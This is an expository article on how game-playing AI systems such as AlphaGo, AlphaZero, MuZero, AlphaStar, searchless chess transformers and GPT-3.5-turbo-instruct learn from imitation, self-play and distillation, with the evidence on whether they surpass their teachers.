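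Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task in which small language models add 31 numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7, writing out each step. The teacher had a 20% chance of error at each symbol, and after its first error it wrote only random symbols. Students trained on recordings learned nothing, even with more than a million examples. Students that did their own working and received the teacher's corrections reached perfect accuracy only if they always wrote their most likely symbol while practising, and failed when they sampled at a temperature of 1.

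In a second test, the teacher was a language model that solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4. One version of the researchers' method still used the teacher's answers at temperature 4 to train a smaller model to solve some of the problems. The student did better than the teacher did at that temperature, but the teacher already had the necessary knowledge, which the noise from the high temperature had hidden.

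### Better play without new ideas

Zhang and colleagues caution against seeing transcendence as a sign that imitation could lead to superhuman AI. They state that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Low temperatures reduce errors, but the paper presents no evidence that they lead to new abstract reasoning.

The mechanism supports this reading. In a position that many demonstrators have faced, a perfect copy at a low temperature plays the move most of them preferred. It will never play a brilliant move that all of them missed or that only a few of them found. But the game as a whole may be new, since perhaps no player rated below 1000 has ever avoided so many blunders in a row.

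Generalization allows more novelty, because the model can give an answer that none of its sources knew. In Abreu and colleagues' tests, however, every such answer combined two facts that its sources had supplied. The researchers note that their taxonomy does not cover "skill discovery".

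## Watching first, then practising: AlphaGo

ChessFormer outplayed its demonstrators by avoiding their scattered mistakes, but it learned only from their games. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, used imitation as the first stage of its training. A network learned to predict strong players' moves, and a copy of that network then improved through self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the finished program was the first to beat a human professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

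### Copying 160,000 games

The 160,000 games came from KGS, an online Go server, and their players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur ranks. The games contained 29.4 million positions. The team trained the network by behavioural cloning on all but a million of these, and rotated and reflected each one to get eight versions.

The network did not have to work out the rules. Its input showed which moves were legal, how many stones each would capture, and whether each would succeed in a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board. The network assigned probabilities only to legal moves.

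The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. It was too slow to be useful in a match, because it averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board and needed 55 milliseconds per position. The version AlphaGo used in its matches needed five milliseconds and predicted 55.4% of the moves. The slower network won 69% of the games when the two played each other directly, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search.

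Without search, the imitation network had an Elo rating of 1517, compared with 2908 for Fan Hui, the European champion. The Go program Pachi, ranked 2 dan on KGS, had a rating of 1298, and another program, Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, had 1929. The imitation network therefore played at about 3 dan, well below the weakest players it had copied. This is only an estimate, because the programs earned their ranks online but got their ratings from games against each other at five seconds per move.

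### Practising against earlier versions

For the self-play stage, the team started with a copy of the imitation network. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting to a single opponent. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network according to

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ ln p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ is the set of numbers inside the network, p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. Behavioural cloning uses the same update without z, so it treats every recorded move as correct. Because of z, training makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. A good move in a lost game also becomes less likely, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins.

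The network played 1.28 million games in one day. It then won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move and the network used no search. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

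The improvement looks smaller against Pachi than against the imitation network. The imitation network's Elo rating of 1517 implies that it would already have won about 78% of its games against Pachi. The comparison is rough because Pachi had different settings in the two tests, but a network that practises only against earlier versions of itself may learn to exploit weaknesses that other programs don't have.

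Some of the gain may also come from less random play, similar to the effect of lowering the temperature. In these tests, the practised network chose moves at random according to its probabilities. Self-play tends to concentrate those probabilities on one move, so the network would make fewer unlikely blunders even if its top-ranked moves had not changed. The 80% win rate does not show how much of the gain came from this effect and how much from better top-ranked moves.

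### What search and the value network added

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a small selection of them. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, where

u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed this move in earlier simulations, P is the probability the imitation network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%. After the search has tried the first move 11 times and the second not at all, the first move's bonus is proportional to 0.60/12, or 0.05, and the second's is proportional to 0.10. The search will try the second move next unless the first has a clearly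 better evaluation.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and averages the results. A value network estimates which player will win, and a much simpler policy plays the game out to the end in what is called a rollout. This policy matches only 24.2% of human moves, but it chooses a move in two millionths of a second. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move the search tried most often.

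The human games were not enough to train the value network. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, and the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore had the practised network play more than 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors on training and test positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

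They measured the contribution of each component by removing it:

| Version of AlphaGo on a single machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network without search | 1517 |
| Search without the imitation network | 2077 |
| Search without rollouts | 2177 |
| Search without the value network | 2416 |
| Search with all three components | 2890 |

Search and evaluation together raised the imitation network's rating by almost 1,400 points. A version that ran on many machines reached a rating of 3140. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones.

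The imitation network was better than the practised network at suggesting moves for the search to examine, even though the practised network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play trains a network to find the single best one. The finished program therefore still used the imitation network to suggest moves, while the practised network had played the games that trained the value network.

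### Removing the human games

A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that starts with random numbers, predicts both the next move and the winner, and learns only from self-play.

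AlphaGo Zero searches before every move in its training games. For each position, the search produces a set of move probabilities π, based on how often it tried each move. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small term that discourages very large numbers inside the network. Here v is the network's prediction of the result, z is the actual result, and p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a. The second part is the cross-entropy loss from behavioural cloning, with the search in the role of demonstrator. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so copying it improves the network. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. A human archive can't provide this, because its moves stay the same however good the learner becomes.

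To compare the two ways of learning, the team trained another network of the same design on the KGS games. Each network trained for three days:

| Test | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winners of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours, with both using search. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may play in a way that differs in kind from human play. The result also shows that move-matching accuracy can be a poor guide to strength, even between networks of the same design. (The manuscript's text credits the human-trained network with better predictions of the winners, but the errors in its table show the opposite.)

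The two networks had the same design, but their training data differed in quantity and detail as well as source. The human-trained network learned from 160,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three days of training. The human records also gave only one move for each position, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gave a probability for every move. The human-trained network might have lost because the players it learned from were weaker, because it saw fewer games, or because it learned less from each position.

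AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences of human Go and later favoured some variations that professionals had not known. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, but it learned ladders only much later, although they are among the first things people learn.

### How long it took to pass earlier programs

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had first learned from human games and had beaten leading professionals online by 60 games to 0.

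AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish in chess after four hours of training. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points.

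The papers give the number of games for complete training runs. If each run produced games at a steady rate, these are the approximate numbers needed to pass each opponent:

| Learner | Opponent | Training time | Games of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human-trained network of the same design | Under 24 hours | Under 1.6 million |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | 2.5 million |
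| AlphaZero (Go) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 5 million |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish | 4 hours | 19 million |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo, a champion program | Under 2 hours | Under 4 million |

These are the times when the learners passed other programs. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human players earlier in its four hours. In Go, AlphaGo Lee allows a more direct comparison with humans, since it had beaten Lee Sedol in a match.

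### What "quickly" means

Whether AlphaZero learned Go more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero depends on the measure. AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee in less than a quarter of the time AlphaGo Zero needed, but played about twice as many games. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600. If their games were about equally long, AlphaZero did nearly the same total amount of search in less time.

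AlphaZero could do so because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate its games and 64 newer ones to train its network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games that 5,000 chips produced in four hours. A person playing continuously, at 12 minutes per game, would need more than 400 years to play 19 million games.

How the original AlphaGo's two training stages compare also depends on the measure. Imitation used 160,000 games and took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Self-play used eight times as many games but took one day on the same number of processors. Even the number of games seen is ambiguous, because training went over the human positions many times.

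More computing can partly replace new experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of MuZero on 57 Atari video games. One version learned from 20 billion frames of play. The other used only 200 million, a hundredth as many, but repeatedly searched its old games again to find better moves to learn from. Both trained for 12 hours. The first version's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, and the second's was 731%.

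### MuZero and the rules

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used a simulator programmed with the exact rules of the game. During search, it worked out the position after each move, listed the legal replies, and detected the end of the game. MuZero replaces this simulator with a learned model made of three parts. The first converts the recent board positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. The third uses a hidden state to predict good moves and the likely winner.

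During training, MuZero takes a position from one of its own games and runs the next five moves through this model. At each step, it compares its predictions with the search's move probabilities and the game's result. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps the network choose moves and predict results, so it doesn't need to represent the board accurately.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model remained reliable in Go when the search had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari games, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

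The paper's abstract says that MuZero learned "without any knowledge of the game rules". That describes the search, but MuZero still received a good deal of information about the game:

- the legal moves in the actual position before each search, though not in the positions it imagined;
- the true position after every move, from a program that applied the rules;
- the result when the game ended, as a win, draw or loss;
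- the last eight board positions in Go and shogi, and the last 100 in chess.

The chess history was that long so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, and this choice drew on knowledge of the rules. MuZero could consider illegal moves inside the search, but Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred in its games. Othello-GPT learned to avoid illegal moves for a similar reason, but it only read other players' games, while MuZero chose its own moves and learned from what followed.

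### AlphaStar

DeepMind used imitation followed by practice again in AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Players build armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar on recorded games by people in roughly the top 22% of players. After imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players, toward the lower end of the group it had imitated.

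After further training in a league of AI players, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. In StarCraft, ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, because one may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The league therefore kept earlier versions as opponents and included players trained to find weaknesses in the main players. The human games were still useful at this stage because training penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation.

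### Do human examples hold a learner back?

The AlphaGo Zero paper argues that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. Others drew stronger conclusions. Computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), wrote that reinforcement learning can produce much stronger systems than methods that rely on human expertise. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* said that ending that reliance removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become".

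The evidence supports a limit on how well a system can play if it only imitates a fixed set of games, though that limit need not be exactly the level of the best demonstrator. The evidence for a limit is much weaker when the system goes on to practise. AlphaGo Master started from human moves and still won all 60 of its games against top professionals. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but the match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts that AlphaGo Zero did not.

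AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is even harder to attribute to training without human games. When the AlphaGo Zero team trained different network designs on the same set of self-play games, one change added more than 600 Elo points and another added about 600. These changes could account for much of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee.

Human games helped most at the start, when the human-trained network was the better player in the AlphaGo Zero comparison. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go by hand, but in 2016 imitation gave AlphaGo a reasonable selection of moves to search. AlphaGo Zero later learned Go without human examples, but it had to play millions of games instead.

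Three conditions made that possible. A program could apply the rules of Go exactly, so every training game was a real game. A computer could determine the result of each game without human judgement. Games required only computing time, so the program could lose as many as it needed to while learning. Self-play also supplied an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, so even as a beginner the program won about half its games and could learn which moves led to wins.

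StarCraft II meets these conditions too, yet AlphaStar relied on human games. A StarCraft II game involves thousands of actions, and a player who acts at random is unlikely to discover a sensible strategy. In Go, two random players will finish a game with a winner, which gives the learner something to improve on.

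## Copying a chess engine's judgement: DeepMind's searchless network

AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that improved along with it, while a later Google DeepMind project used a fixed teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the judgements of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger system is called distillation. Stockfish relies on search, and the team wanted to know how much of its strength a network could keep without searching.

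### A grade for every legal move

The positions came from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. After removing duplicates, the team had about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to calculate one at a time. The team ignored the moves the players had chosen and the results of their games.

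Stockfish normally gives its evaluations in centipawns, so the team converted them with a formula from Lichess:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn gives a 59% chance of winning, and a lead of five pawns gives 86%.

The network, a transformer, reads a position written as a line of text, followed by one possible move. It divides the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal bands and gives a probability to each. To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, runs the network on each one, and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Neither the program nor the network examines the opponent's possible replies.

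Because the program supplies the legal moves, the network can play well without having learned the rules. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose from every move that the notation can express, its first choice was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. Its training data included no grades for illegal moves, so its outputs for them were meaningless. A version trained to predict Stockfish's move picked a legal move 99.5% of the time.

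### Two very different ratings

The largest network has 270 million parameters. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in 174 games against people. In a separate set of 228 games, almost all against bots, it reached only 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap:

- People often resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game.
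- People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably.

Strong players who reviewed its games found support for the last of these, since a single tactical blunder decided most of the games it lost to bots. They also described its style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that give an opponent difficult decisions. This style may work better against people with only a few minutes on the clock than against engines.

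The version of Stockfish that graded the moves had a Lichess rating of 2713 from games against bots. The network's rating of 2895 came from games against people, so it doesn't show that the network surpassed Stockfish. In a tournament where the programs played each other, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. By the Elo formula, the network should score about 9% against Stockfish.

### Moves compared with grades

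The team also trained small networks, with nine million parameters, each to predict one of three things: the value of each legal move, the value of the position, or the move Stockfish considered best. Predicting Stockfish's best move is behavioural cloning with Stockfish as the demonstrator. A network that predicts position values evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

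| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved (same games) | Elo lead over cloning (same games) | Elo lead over cloning (same number of examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each legal move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's chosen move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When the networks learned from the same million games, the one that predicted the value of each move had about 30 times as many examples as the others, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the move-value network was no longer stronger than the one that predicted the value of positions. Both were still about 250 Elo points stronger than the cloning network, which means an expected score of about 81% against it.

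Stockfish's choice of move contains less information than its estimate of each move's winning chances. Suppose it gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 8%. The cloning loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the first move, so it penalises the 61% move as much as the 8% move. A network that learns the winning chances can tell that the second move is almost as good as the first and the third is a blunder.

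Some of the 250-point gap may come from how the networks play rather than what they learned. The two value networks evaluate about 30 options before each move, while the cloning network processes the position once. In the tournament, AlphaZero without search was 215 points stronger when it evaluated the position after every legal move than when it played the move its policy rated highest. For Leela, the difference was 126 points. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloning network would largely catch up if it were trained on the engine's probabilities for all the moves instead of only its first choice, but they did not test this.

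A builder who has an engine also gets more from it by training a network on its grades. In this experiment, Stockfish had to grade every legal move to find its preferred one, but the cloning network received only the top-graded move.

### Is this still watching?

The cloning network comes closest to learning as a spectator does, because it is trained only on which move a strong player would choose. But Stockfish chose those moves in positions from games played by people, as KataGo did for VideoWorld, so the training data included positions that a spectator at Stockfish's own games would rarely see.

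The network with the 2895 rating learned from a chess engine's grade for every legal move in each position, including blunders that nobody had played. A learner who only watches games doesn't get these grades, so the rating is poor evidence of how well such a learner could play.

### Where the student falls short

The network receives only the current position, so it can't apply the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. As a partial fix, the program checks whether a move would complete the repetition and, if so, sets that move's value to 50%. But the network can't detect a repetition several moves ahead, so an opponent may still force one.

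The network also has trouble finishing won games. The team recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves got the same grade as a mate in five. With no memory of its earlier plan, the network could switch back and forth between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network graded them all above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The network's Lichess ratings therefore include some help from the engine it had learned from.

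The network also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the nine-million-parameter version was rated 1539 against bots, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

A better teacher would probably not have helped much. When Stockfish had ten times as long to grade each move, a small network trained on those grades solved no more puzzles. Making the student larger helped, but less each time. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points in the tournament, and doubling the size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues consider the method unlikely to produce a student much stronger than its teacher. A network could in principle average out some of Stockfish's scattered errors, as ChessFormer did with human ones, but here the student's own errors far outweighed any such gain.

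### A design that fits the board

By 2026, Chessformer, the network architecture behind Maia-3, had produced stronger play without search. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token. DeepMind's network reads the board as a line of text, which puts opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. Chessformer instead uses the whole position to calculate how strongly each square should influence every other. In small networks, this added 83 Elo points over a standard way of representing the squares' locations.

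Monroe and colleagues trained a Chessformer network with 191 million parameters, Leela-CF, on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. Leela-CF learned to predict how the search divided its attention among the moves and who won the game. The team then compared it with other networks, all playing without search:

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Computing per move (billions of operations) |
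|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Evaluates the position after every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF | Plays its most likely move | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | Grades every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network | Evaluates the position after every legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Older Leela network | Plays its most likely move | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

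Even when it evaluated each position only once, Leela-CF had a higher rating than DeepMind's network and used about a fiftieth of the computation. This fits the suspicion that cloning works much better when the learner is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all the moves. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the two networks also had different designs and teachers.

Replacing the older network with Leela-CF also improved the complete Leela engine, adding more than 100 Elo points with search switched on. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition for engines, and beat Stockfish in the final of one of them.

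### Queen: an engine's network with a language model

Queen, a system from Princeton, can explain its chess moves in words. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe it in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. It connects a Leela network with 240 million parameters, which processes the board position, to a general-purpose language model with three billion. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's internal activations as it writes an explanation, a recommended move and a predicted continuation.

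The researchers first trained the connecting layers to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained the model on about 8,600 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, after using Stockfish to remove those that recommended bad or illegal moves. At this stage the model had a rating of 1782.

Queen then went through seven more rounds of training. In each round, it analysed a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combined the analyses of the later positions into a new explanation of the original one, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish, a much stronger player, supplied a good move when all three suggestions were poor, and rejected new explanations whose recommended line was worse than the old one's.

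Queen's final rating was 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol, which had written Queen's first examples. Queen was still rated below its strongest source, the Leela network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* gives that network alone a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Queen's rating is only a rough estimate because it comes from 32 games, all against engines. It is also weak evidence of how Queen would do against people, although the paper compares it with the median grandmaster's Lichess rating of 2730.

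To see how much Queen depended on Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They did this after the GPT-5.6-Sol training but before the seven rounds, when Queen's rating with Leela was 1782. Without Leela, the rating was 514, and the share of puzzles in which the model's first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. A rating of 514 is probably the lowest the method could give, because another model that lost all 32 of its games received the same rating.

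Leela's network wasn't enough by itself, however, because the language model first had to learn to interpret the network's activations. A version that kept the network but skipped the questions about the board also had a rating of 514.

To check whether Queen had only learned to repeat Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation, the researchers tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. Queen disagreed with Leela in 53.8% of them. This is weak evidence of independence, because even a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela would often choose differently in such positions. Queen's explanations were weaker than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, rated Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61.

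### Do these networks plan ahead?

A network that plays well without search may rely entirely on patterns in the current position, or it may have learned to consider future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of such look-ahead in an earlier Leela network. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its decision to move the knight.

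To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the changed puzzle into the original. Doing this to the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. On average, it was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most influential of the remaining squares would reduce it only to 37%. (This comparison leaves out the square the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands.)

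They also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the second move back to the landing square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

As with Othello-GPT, the experiments that change the activations are the strongest evidence here, but they cover only difficult tactical puzzles and a single line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

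This Leela network learned by copying the results of an earlier network's searches. Those results showed how much the search had favoured each move, but not the continuations it had examined. Copying a planner's decisions can therefore teach a network to do some planning. It is less clear whether human moves could teach the same thing, because Jenner and colleagues did not test a network trained on them. Maia-3 has a similar design and did learn from human moves, but Carlson concluded that it fails to reproduce the calculation behind the best players' choices.

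The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same Leela network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these failed puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

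Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to favour safe play in general. When they altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, but in a general test these were far fewer than the puzzles it gained.

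These mistakes did not come from the search that produces Leela's training data. When the researchers ran that search on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network had probably never seen such positions in training, so it applied a pattern that works in ordinary games but fails in these puzzles. A network trained to copy a search can therefore play worse than the search partly because it works out the right move but does not play it.

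## Language models that picked up chess from text

DeepMind's searchless network and Leela only play chess, and their builders chose the training data for that purpose. A general-purpose language model learns to predict all kinds of text, of which chess games are only a small part. In September 2023, people outside OpenAI discovered that one of the company's language models played chess about as well as a good club player. OpenAI's chat models of the time, including the more advanced GPT-4, played badly and often broke the rules.

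### A text model that plays chess

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text that the user starts. A chat model has had further training on conversations and replies to messages.

To play chess with a completion model, a program prompts it with the start of a PGN game record. A few header lines give the event, the players' names and their ratings, followed by the moves so far. The program plays the first move in the model's continuation on a board, adds that move and the opponent's reply to the record, and prompts the model again. The prompt contains no diagram of the board, no rules and no request to win.

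Slatton (2023) tried this on 18 September with a header like a grandmaster game's. The model easily beat a Stockfish level he rated at 1700, lost respectably to the next level, which he rated at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. He estimated the model's own rating at around 1800. Earlier, he had tried to build a chess bot from GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000. He gave it detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason, but it lost badly to an engine limited to the shallowest search. After the September test, he advised staying close to a pure list of moves.

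Another programmer, whose post appears in Slatton's thread, had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. He also estimated the model's rating at about 1800, and 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the model to Lichess so that anyone could play against it. It could beat Carlini, a casual player.

### A test with 878 games

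Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, objected that most early tests covered particular models, prompts and engines with only a few games, so he ran a more systematic one. On a budget of $100, he collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. In most of them the opponent was Stockfish 16, at levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The ratings in this table count a game with an illegal move as a loss:

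| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | Too few points to estimate |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion (older) | 52 | 98% | Not estimated |

Acher estimated each model's rating by taking the average rating of its opponents and adjusting it for the model's score. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in 439 games, or 32%, which puts it about 130 rating points below its opponents, who averaged about 1825. GPT-4's rating is much less certain because it scored only 4.5 points in 94 games.

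The 16% figure understates how reliable gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was. In 49 of the 70 games with an illegal move, the model wrote "1-0", which is how PGN records a win for White, and it was almost always playing Black. Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of these positions, and White had a forced checkmate or a large advantage in 44, so the model was in effect resigning. In other games, it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, or began to write a comment, as in annotated games. Only six games, or 1.4%, contained a move that was impossible on the board. Of the eight such moves Acher examined, three would have exposed the king to check by moving a pinned piece, and three jumped over a piece in the way.

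GPT-4's errors were more serious, because nearly all of them were moves that the position didn't allow.

Acher also calculated a rating of 1743 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from the games without illegal moves. That figure is probably too high, since it excludes dozens of games in which the model had conceded a lost position. Temperature made a bigger difference, with a rating over all games of 1742 at a temperature of 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Acher's final estimate, based on the lower temperature, was 1750 ± 50.

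We would expect a gap of more than 200 points if a low temperature removed scattered errors, as it did for ChessFormer. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because only about 100 of the games used the higher temperature.

Memorised games probably don't explain these results. In 73 games, the model and Stockfish took over after ten random moves, and the model made an illegal move in only two. These positions were often too one-sided to use for rating the model. Acher also had the model play 61 games against a program that moved at random. The model won 44 and drew one. The other 16 ended because of notation errors, mostly incomplete promotions.

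### Continuing the game as people would

A model that continues a game record doesn't always choose the move most likely to win. Carlini gave one such model a game that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. Black does best to develop normally, but the model brought out Black's king as well. This is one of the worst replies available, but it is common because people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and their opponents often copy them.

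Carlini also tested whether the model's play depended on the moves that led to a position. He took puzzles from Lichess games and gave the model the full record of each game up to the puzzle. He then used a program to find another legal sequence of moves that led to the same position. These sequences were absurd, with players giving away queens for no reason. The model did only about half as well after them as after the real games.

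He suggests that the model may have treated the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match, or that the moves may have disrupted its internal representation of the board. Karvonen's later experiments on Chess-GPT suggest that both can happen, since raising the skill signal recovered only part of the score lost after random moves.

If the model adjusts to the apparent level of the players, the names and ratings in the header might matter too. Carlini's header described a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, but he didn't think this made much difference. Acher compared two headers at a temperature of 0 and got ratings of 1742 and 1752 for the model. Both headers described strong players, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would play if the header listed players rated 1000.

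Slatton also noticed that after the model made a bad move against a stronger version of Stockfish, it could still predict the reply that exploited the mistake. He suggested that adding a small amount of search could raise its rating above 2000.

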